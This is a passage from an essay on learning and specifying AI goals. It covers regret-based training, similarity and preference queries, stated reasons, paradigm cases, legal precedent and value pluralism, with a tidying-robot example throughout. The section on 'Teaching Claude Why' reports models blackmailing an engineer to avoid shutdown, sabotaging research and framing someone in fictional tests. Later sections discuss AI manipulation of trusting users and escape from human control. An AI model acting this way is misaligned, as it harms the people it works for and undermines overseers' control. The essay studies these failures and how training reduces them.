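Stuart Armstrong has worked on a similar idea for agents. The forum series *Concept Extrapolation* defines concept extrapolation as the skill of safely extending a concept or goal from a narrow training situation to a more general one. Armstrong and colleagues applied it to CoinRun, where agents learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Their agent, ACE, first explored 50 levels in which the coin had moved, without receiving any reward. An algorithm compared the agent's observations with the training levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The agent could then show a person one picture of success under each function and learn which was right.

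| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Crude program that moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE without an answer, maximising the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE after one answer | 71.70% |

According to the paper's abstract, ACE uses no new reward information in the new levels. This is true of the version that averages the two rewards, but the best result depends on someone choosing between the pictures. The company's algorithm is also secret, so other researchers can't check how it produced exactly the two candidates that mattered.

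Averaging works tolerably in CoinRun because an agent can often both reach the end of a level and get the coin, but a robot deciding whether to keep a drawing or throw it away can't do both.

### Levels chosen for regret

A different approach uses the reward function to judge behavior and focuses on finding cases that distinguish between rival goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a rival goal to "find the cheese", and a maze with the cheese elsewhere usually distinguishes between them.

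Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then averages at most 0.01 less than a perfect one. Training never finds the exact best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best, it may produce this mouse. The paper proves more generally that ordinary training can produce an agent with the wrong goal whenever levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one are no more common than training's margin of error.

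The remedy is to choose levels by *regret*, the gap between the best possible score on a level $\theta$ and the score of the agent's policy $\pi$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

An automatic opponent looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. The corner-loving mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner but may have a regret of 1 when it is elsewhere, so the opponent keeps choosing mazes with the cheese outside the corner, and nobody has to think of the rival goal in advance. If the opponent looked for low scores instead, it might choose mazes in which walls surround the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on any mix of levels from the same space.

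In practice the opponent is imperfect. Agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal in the corner mazes unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, far more than the 2% that brought a large improvement in CoinRun. The regret-based methods needed only 1%, and some needed less. Agents trained with the strongest version learned the right goal in all three games tested, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But that version used a program that computed the best possible score for each maze, which designers of real systems usually won't have.

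A more realistic version estimates regret as the agent's highest score so far on a level minus its recent average score there. In a game with keys and chests, this version did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely got a high score by luck on the distinguishing levels, so its estimated regret on them was small and the opponent didn't choose them.

The proof also assumes that the reward is right on the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers often get rare cases wrong. If they do, the method could make things worse. For example, a reward function might mistakenly give the robot a point for removing unsigned drawings. An ordinary training run might contain so few drawings that the mistake has no effect. A regret-seeking opponent would fill the training with drawings, because a robot that keeps them misses out on points, and would continue until the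 robot stopped keeping them.

### Which two are alike?

Methods that compare rules must state those rules in terms of features, and the owner's verdicts may not reveal which features she uses. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ask about the features separately. A person watches three movements of a robot arm and picks the two most alike. Her answer should depend on what matters to her across many tasks, such as how close the arm comes to a laptop. Her preferred distance may change from day to day, since she wants a full mug kept away from the laptop but doesn't mind an empty one passing nearby.

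The network learns to place similar movements close together. If a person picks $A$ and $B$ as the similar pair and leaves out $N$, the training reduces

$$\max(d(A,B) - d(A,N) + m,\ 0) + \max(d(B,A) - d(B,N) + m,\ 0),$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between two items in the network and $m$ is a margin. Take the owner's ratings from the previous section, in which the passport and the drawing go together and the flyer is the odd one out. Model A puts the passport 5 from the drawing, 3 from the flyer, and the drawing 4 from the flyer. With $m = 1$ its penalty is $(25 - 9 + 1) + (25 - 16 + 1) = 27$, so training would pull the passport and the drawing together. Model B, with distances of 2, 5 and 6, has a penalty of zero.

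In simulation, features learned from similarity questions helped a robot learn new preferences better than features learned from preference questions. The preference-trained features sometimes did worse than a network with random weights, probably because they had picked up accidental patterns in the preferences. But the method needs many similarity questions. With the simulated arm, 100 questions gave no measurable benefit, and the clear advantage came with 1,000.

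Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each. The resulting features predicted the true ones about twice as well as a random network, and they worked nearly as well for a person whose answers the researchers had left out. They also improved the learning of people's preferences, but much less than in simulation. Some participants judged the same movements differently from another viewing angle, and some couldn't decide how to weigh closeness to the table against closeness to the laptop, which is Goodman's difficulty again. Bobu and colleagues had also told participants which two features mattered, and they admit that this "almost 'engineered'" the answers.

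### Questions about what the teaching missed

People can't attend to everything at once when they show a robot how to do a task. Someone teaching it to carry coffee may avoid the laptop but forget to keep the mug away from a person sitting nearby. The robot may then conclude that the mug's distance from the person doesn't matter, or even that closer is better. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) try to have the robot find such gaps and ask about them.

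Their method sorts a list of candidate features into those the person taught well, those the person taught poorly, and those irrelevant to the task. It separates the first two groups with an earlier technique that looks at how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. To identify irrelevant features, the researchers ask a language model ten times whether each one matters to the task and take the majority answer.

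The robot represents what it believes about each feature's weight by a bell curve. Ignoring correlations between features, its starting belief about weight $w_l$ is proportional to

$$e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lambda_l (w_l - \mu_l)^2},$$

where $\mu_l$ is the robot's best guess and a larger $\lambda_l$ means more confidence. The researchers call the belief that results from the sorting an *informed prior*.

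| Feature | Group | Best guess $\mu_l$ | Confidence $\lambda_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | well taught | from the demonstrations | from the demonstrations |
| Distance to the person | poorly taught | none | 0, so every weight is equally likely |
| Distance to an apple | irrelevant | 0 | higher when more of the ten answers call it irrelevant |

The robot then shows the person two movements and asks which she prefers. It chooses the pair with the highest expected *information gain*,

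$$I = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q[H(w \mid q)],$$

where $H$ measures the robot's uncertainty in bits and $q$ is her answer. For example, the robot may think it equally likely that she wants the mug far from her or close to her. If her answers are right 90% of the time, a pair that differs in that distance gains about 0.53 bits. A pair that differs only in distance to the laptop gains almost nothing if the robot is already sure about the laptop. The standard method uses the same formula, but it starts from what the demonstrations seemed to show about every feature. It may therefore be confidently wrong about the person and spend its first questions undoing the error.

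Finally, the robot says what it is unsure about and asks her to concentrate on that. When it interprets her answer, it assumes she ignored everything else.

Merker and colleagues simulated two tasks, each with four relevant features and four distractors, and tested every way of leaving one or two relevant features out of the teaching. Across these 20 set-ups, the informed prior beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The headline gain of up to 30.8% came from one set-up after four questions, so the 13.0% average is more representative. When the sorting wrongly marked a well-taught feature as poorly taught, the robot discarded a good estimate and started out worse.

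In the simulations, when the teaching had missed one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance then declined. The answers showed how the person felt about the missing feature but not how to weigh it against the others. Similarly, the owner's photo and ticket stub didn't show how to weigh memories against a tidy home.

Twelve people then answered the questions with and without the informed prior, and with and without explanations. The prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it most. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, though participants didn't clearly prefer having them. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another liked balancing the features.

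This is good evidence that focused questions help people convey a goal. It is weaker evidence for the whole method, because the researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features, used simulated demonstrations, and told participants which four goals to pursue. In ordinary life, people also have to choose the goal, and an explanation may change their choice. If the owner's answer about her father's voicemails depends on what she was asked just before, a robot that tells her to focus on clutter will probably change it.

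### Rules that are not on the list

All of these methods choose among candidates they are given. When Merker and colleagues ran their method on a real robot arm carrying a knife past a stove and a cat, the stove feature measured distance to the middle of the cooktop. The arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still score well, and no answer about that feature would have corrected this.

The filter for irrelevant features raises a similar worry. The language model is instructed to count a feature as relevant only if a typical person would expect clear harm from ignoring it, and to count doubtful features as irrelevant. That is sensible for a mug of coffee, but suppose the owner keeps a pebble from the beach where she scattered her father's ashes. A typical person tidying a room wouldn't care where a pebble came from, so the robot would start out nearly sure that the origin doesn't matter.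 If it also asked her to concentrate on other features, it would learn nothing about pebbles from her answers.

A longer list of rules makes such omissions less likely but requires more questions. With 20 yes-or-no properties and no restriction on the rules, the robot would need to ask over a million questions. If it considers only rules of the form "keep it if it has all of these properties", 20 questions are enough. For each property, it asks about an object that lacks that property and has the other 19.

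That saving depends on the owner's rule fitting the restriction. If her rule is "keep it if I would miss it *or* if it belongs to someone else", all 20 objects satisfy it. She says "keep" each time, and the robot concludes that no property is required and it should keep everything. It can tell that no rule on its list fits only because her earlier verdict on the food wrapper contradicts this conclusion.

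### Verdicts nobody can give

A distinguishing case is useful only if the person can judge it. For the code-judging agent that Friedl and colleagues describe, "report whether the code works" and "report what the engineer would say" differ exactly when the engineer is mistaken. Unless someone can check the code another way, asking her about these cases would favor the wrong interpretation, because her mistaken answers would match the second one.

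MIRI gives the example of a system that writes stories for a human judge. A plagiarised story satisfies "copy a good story" but not "write a good story". However, copying a story is easier than detecting the copy, because the judge would have to know the source. The talk suggests training the system to produce a report that helps the judge, but acknowledges that the report could mislead her too.

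Sometimes the person could judge the case but isn't there. The robot can put doubtful items in a box until she comes home, because keeping an item can be undone. Suppose the loss is 100 for throwing away an item she wants, 1 for keeping rubbish and 3 for interrupting her. If there is a 10% chance that she wants the item, the expected loss is 10 for throwing it away, 3 for asking and 0.9 for keeping it, so the robot should keep it and not interrupt her. Caution has a downside when the box fills with flyers, or when a robot that has learned to avoid unfamiliar things, as in inverse reward design, also avoids something she would have loved.

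Other choices have no safe option like the box. Suppose a stranger at the door says the owner's friend sent him for a parcel the owner is looking after. Giving it to the wrong man means a loss of 100, and so does turning the right one away. If the chances are even, asking the owner avoids an expected loss of 50, while interrupting her means a loss of only 3. If she is on a plane and can't be reached, the expected loss is 50 whether or not the stranger gets the parcel.

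## Would stated principles, reasons or model cases settle it?

The robot could skip most of its questions if the owner gave her reasons. Her six original verdicts were consistent with 64 rules, but if she says "I'm keeping the passport because I would miss it", she names the property she cares about.

When she says she is keeping the passport because she would miss it, she also implies a verdict on something she hasn't judged. On a natural reading, she means that she would throw away an item otherwise like the passport that she wouldn't miss, such as the junk letter, which also carries a name and lay in a drawer. If she adds that she is throwing away the flyer because she wouldn't miss it, she implies that she would keep something otherwise like the flyer that she would miss, such as the child's drawing.

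| What the robot has to go on | New item it settles | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| The six verdicts | none | 64 |
| Her reason for keeping the passport | junk letter: throw away | 32 |
| Her reason for throwing away the flyer as well | child's drawing: keep | 16 |
| "All that matters is whether I would miss it" | every item | 1 |

Two reasons therefore achieve the same thing as two distinguishing cases, without her having to think of either case. The last row goes further because, as a complete principle, it excludes every other consideration. She may not mean to exclude them all. If the drawing has gone mouldy, she might want it thrown away however much she would miss it.

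### What does "miss" mean?

People can also read the words of a stated principle in more than one way when they apply it to new cases. The owner would miss her phone charger by this evening, but she might not miss the drawing for ten years. She could explain that to "miss" something is to regret losing it a year from now. The robot would then need to know whether she has lost a drawing if she still has a photograph of it. Each explanation adds words that need interpreting, just as Kripke's sceptic could reinterpret "count" after reinterpreting "plus".

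Wittgenstein replies in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that following a rule can't always require another interpretation, or nobody would ever follow one. He compares a rule to a signpost. Nothing in the wood or paint forces a walker to go the way it points rather than the opposite way. On this view, shared practice ends the regress, because walkers go the right way by a custom they have learned, without consulting a further rule about how to read signposts.

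Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, apply these ideas to AI. They argue that when developers assemble training data or write fixed guardrails, they should control the same factors that lead people to follow rules in the same way. They add that techniques that already work fit their framework. This is only modest support, because many other accounts of learning from examples would fit the same techniques. The support would be stronger if the framework suggested a new technique that worked.

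Language models learn from a vast record of how people use words, which probably explains why short instructions often work. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) describes an experiment in which Sandipan Kundu and colleagues gave a model a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity. The model behaved fairly well and detected harmfulness better than a model trained on human preferences, though more specific principles gave better control over particular behaviours. Kundu and colleagues also warned that a model fills in a vague principle from its training data, which may favour some people's understanding of "good" in ways that are hard to see before anyone uses the model. So practice may end the regress for a language model too, but developers don't choose exactly whose practice the model learns.

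### Teaching a model why

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons help in training. Most of them work at Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Each test gives the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

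The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it always refused the unethical option, but this helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses with extra instructions telling the model, for example, to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception, and removed those instructions before training. The model still refused in every example but discussed its ethical obligations at more length.

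In another set of examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round some form of oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act on more of the network without human approval. The model declines to pick a number and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. The table gives the size of each training set in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

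| Extra training | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Refusals in test-like scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because the advice conversations look so unlike the tests. A model that had only learned to refuse in scenarios resembling its training would have had little basis for refusing in the tests. The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. By contrast, Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, directly on test-like scenarios. It almost never used blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than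 Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

It is less clear that the reasons made the difference. Even the plain refusals contained some reasoning, so the comparison is between shorter and fuller reasoning. In one published example, the model's stated reason for refusing to sabotage a rival system is that doing so would compromise its own integrity. The extra instructions also called for transparency and deference to human decisions, so the responses may have differed in what the model did as well as how it explained itself.

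The same doubt applies to the advice data. As a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The unrewritten answers were still advice about dilemmas, and most of them presumably gave reasons. The rewriting may have helped by improving those reasons or by improving something else, such as the judgement behind the advice. A cleaner test would be to train another model on the best answers with the explanations deleted.

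Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, in which the narrator can explain why a character acts as it does. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had probably done more than memorise it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so a model can evidently learn how a principle applies to Claude without fully treating it as its own.

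Anthropic trained these models, used Claude to write the training data, and ran the tests, so it had an interest in a good result. The researchers say that other organisations' models may respond differently and call for replication across laboratories. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward. The wording of two values is almost no guide to how training on one affects the other, so developers who teach a principle still have to measure what else changes.

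### The nearest paradigm case

Another option is to specify values by a few model cases and a rule for extending them. The philosopher Martin Peterson developed a method of this kind in *The Ethics of Technology* (2017), applying Gärdenfors's similarity spaces to ethics. The review *Martin Peterson* quotes the method's four steps, which are roughly as follows.

1. Collect paradigm cases, in which there is almost no doubt about what to do and why.
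2. For each one, identify the principle that best accounts for the verdict.
3. Compare all the cases, old and new, for similarity.
4. Apply to each new case the principle of the nearest paradigm case.

The passport can serve as the paradigm case for "keep what I would miss" and the flyer as the paradigm case for "clear away rubbish". In the earlier comparison of two models, the owner rated the drawing's difference from the passport as 2 and from the flyer as 7. The robot should keep the drawing if it goes by her distances. But model A put the drawing 5 from the passport and 4 from the flyer, so a robot using model A's distances would throw it away. The principles and paradigm cases are the same either way, so the distances alone decide whether the robot keeps the drawing.

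Peterson got his distances by asking several hundred philosophers and students to rate the moral similarity of pairs of cases about technology from 0 (fully similar) to 7 (not similar at all). They also said which of five principles applied to each case: cost-benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy or fairness. He didn't tell them in what respect to compare the cases. The researcher works out afterwards what the dimensions of the space might mean.

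Kristin Shrader-Frechette, in her review of *The Ethics of Technology*, invokes Goodman and asks, "similarity with respect to what?" One person might compare two cases by how catastrophic the consequences could be and another by how fair they are, so averaging their ratings would combine answers to different questions. Peterson doubts that people could compare cases accurately along dimensions fixed in advance. In later surveys of engineering students, he found that average ratings were stable across groups, although individuals differed considerably. This suggests that the ratings aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't settle whether a robot should use the average distances or its owner's when the two disagree.

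Shrader-Frechette's complaint about the case descriptions may be more serious. The descriptions run to 100–200 words, and the one about greenhouse gases covers only sustainability. Most people chose sustainability as the principle that applied. She thinks they might have chosen others as well if the description had included the fact that the countries that emit least will suffer most. Whoever writes the description has already selected many of the respects in which the case can resemble another.

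The order in which cases come up can also change which principle applies to them. Peterson allows a paradigm case to move to the average position of all the cases its principle covers. Suppose cases lie along a line, with one principle's paradigm case at 0 and another's at 10, so that the boundary between the principles is at 5. If a case at 4 comes up first, it falls under the first principle, whose paradigm moves to 2. The boundary moves to 6, so a later case at 5.5 also falls under the first principle. But if the case at 5.5 comes up first, it falls under the second principle, whose paradigm moves to 7.75. The boundary moves to 3.875, so the case at 4 also falls under the second principle.

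Peterson and Gärdenfors have also proposed using such spaces to measure how well an AI system's values match people's. This measure could be useful for comparing systems, but the score would depend on whose ratings shaped the space.

### What counts as a precedent?

Judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States also extend old cases to new ones, by looking for the pattern in earlier decisions and applying it to the new dispute. Caputo compares this with the way an AI model extends its training data, and points out that several rules may fit the precedents equally well.

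Legal philosophers disagree about what should settle a case when a rule's wording doesn't. H.L.A. Hart thought that the general words in a rule have a core of clear meaning and a vague fringe, where a judge has to make a fresh choice in light of social aims. Ronald Dworkin held that moral principles should guide the choice, including principles rooted in the community's political morality. Cass Sunstein puts precedents ahead of general rules and has judges reason by analogy from them, so that people who disagree about principles can still agree about a case.

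However, an analogy needs a relevant likeness. Hart's judge uses social aims to decide which likenesses are relevant, and Dworkin's uses moral principles. A judge who reasons as Sunstein describes probably relies on a sense of relevance that she shares with other lawyers. An AI system that receives only the facts and outcomes of cases would have to determine for itself which likenesses are relevant.

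Judges usually publish their reasons, so a later judge can read why an earlier court decided as it did and argue that a new case lacks the feature that mattered. The owner's verdict on the passport would be a much more useful precedent if it came with reasons too.

Caputo describes a project at the University of Washington that tries to build this information into a collection of cases for AI. The researchers took questions from an online legal advice forum and asked legal experts to assess possible AI responses and say what would have changed their minds. In a case about a mobile game company, for example, it would matter if many of the users were minors. A language model then wrote variants of each case by changing the features the experts had named, and members of the public judged responses to these variants.

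This is a systematic way to produce distinguishing cases. If two cases differ only in the user's age and people judge them differently, age matters. But a feature that no expert mentions may never vary across the cases, and then the collection can't show whether it matters. When Caputo wrote the account, nobody had used the collection to train a language model. Caputo, who has since started working with the team, expects cases to make a model more predictable than abstract principles do, because they show what "fair" means in practice. But Caputo concedes that the model would use its own understanding of fairness to find the pattern in the cases.

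### When a specification stops changing

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) doubts that any fixed specification, whether of rewards, cases or principles, could be enough for a highly capable autonomous system. The argument combines three problems. First, records of what people choose don't establish what anyone ought to choose, which is Hume's point again. Second, Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure, so no set of weights for them is correct. Third, a widely used AI system changes the world its specification was written for.

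Spizzirri argues that the usual remedy for each problem runs into another problem. Designers can avoid a single scale by keeping separate objectives, but the system still has to choose one action, and that choice gives some objectives priority. More data about people's choices can't show which priority is right. Even if it could, the objectives might mean something different after the system had been in use for a while. A principle such as "be helpful and harmless" doesn't solve this either, because it names two values that can conflict and doesn't rank them.

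Consent is the best example. Suppose people train an assistant to get a user's approval before it does anything important. During training, "the user approves" and "the user approves without having been manipulated" fit the same cases. Once the assistant has become part of people's lives and gained their trust, they approve things they would otherwise have refused, and the two rules no longer fit the same cases. Nobody could have collected these new cases beforehand, because they arose only after the assistant had succeeded in gaining that trust.

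Spizzirri objects to closure, the point at which a specification stops responding to what it governs. Regular retraining reduces the problem, but in Spizzirri's view each round only produces "a fresher dead snapshot". Spizzirri instead proposes a system whose values, and the concepts behind them, keep developing through its dealings with people. The proposal leaves open whether anyone can build such a system. Spizzirri also accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited and supervised tools, and doesn't claim to prove that every fixed approach must fail.

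The argument from changing concepts is convincing, but the one from plural values seems weaker. If there is no correct way to weigh a tidy home against memories, a robot can't be faulted for failing to find one. It could still act acceptably by avoiding choices that nearly everyone would reject and leaving the rest to its owner. Spizzirri replies that people can't judge every decision. That is true, but most decisions don't involve a deep conflict of values.

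Openness also carries a risk, because the robot may change the values it is learning. If its tidying had led the owner to see drawings as clutter, a specification that kept learning from her would have recorded a change in her values. Someone has to decide which changes should count, and that decision needs a standard too. Spizzirri similarly argues that preferences about how to settle conflicts between values are themselves values and can also conflict.

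### No single correct extension

So far the owner has usually had an answer for the robot to find. Carlsmith, in an essay on what he calls "human-like philosophy", suggests that some new cases may have no single correct answer. He works at Anthropic but writes there only for himself. He says philosophers often start from familiar uses of a concept and try to extend it to strange cases, much as an AI system generalises beyond its training. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People who start from the same moral practices could extend them in different ways, and perhaps nothing makes one of those ways correct.

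People may still care a great deal how an AI system extends their values. They may want it to do so as they would on reflection, because that method is their own. But they may not understand their method well, and it may differ from person to person. Carlsmith therefore thinks that teaching a system to reason about ethics may be less like teaching it mathematics than like bringing it up in a culture.

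Suppose the owner's child asks an image generator for a picture of a dragon and prints it out. The owner has always kept her child's drawings, which the child both imagined and drew by hand. The child only imagined this one. Her past choices don't show whether she valued the imagination or the handiwork, and she may never have had a view. If she keeps the picture, she is partly deciding what her practice will be. If the robot got that decision wrong, it wouldn't be because it had misread her earlier choices.

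Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. What makes a case borderline often also makes it less important. The owner may be unsure whether the dragon counts as her child's work partly because the child contributed less to it. A system can also ask when it is unsure. A system that stays within a concept such as honesty, without trying to be as honest as possible, has less reason to seek out the strange cases where the concept breaks down. Carlsmith adds that the most dangerous behaviour, such as killing people or escaping from human control, doesn't take subtle philosophy to recognise.

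This seems right about many borderline cases, but not all. For example, it matters enormously to pigs whether they count morally. Carlsmith's own hard case is manipulation. Capable AI systems may soon be able to influence people in ways nobody has thought about and people can't fully follow, so the systems will have to extend the concept of manipulation themselves, and a bad extension could do lasting harm. Asking is also less reliable here than with the dragon. If the robot mentions every evening how calm the house looks without drawings, it could ask its owner whether she minds, but the remarks may already have shaped her answer.
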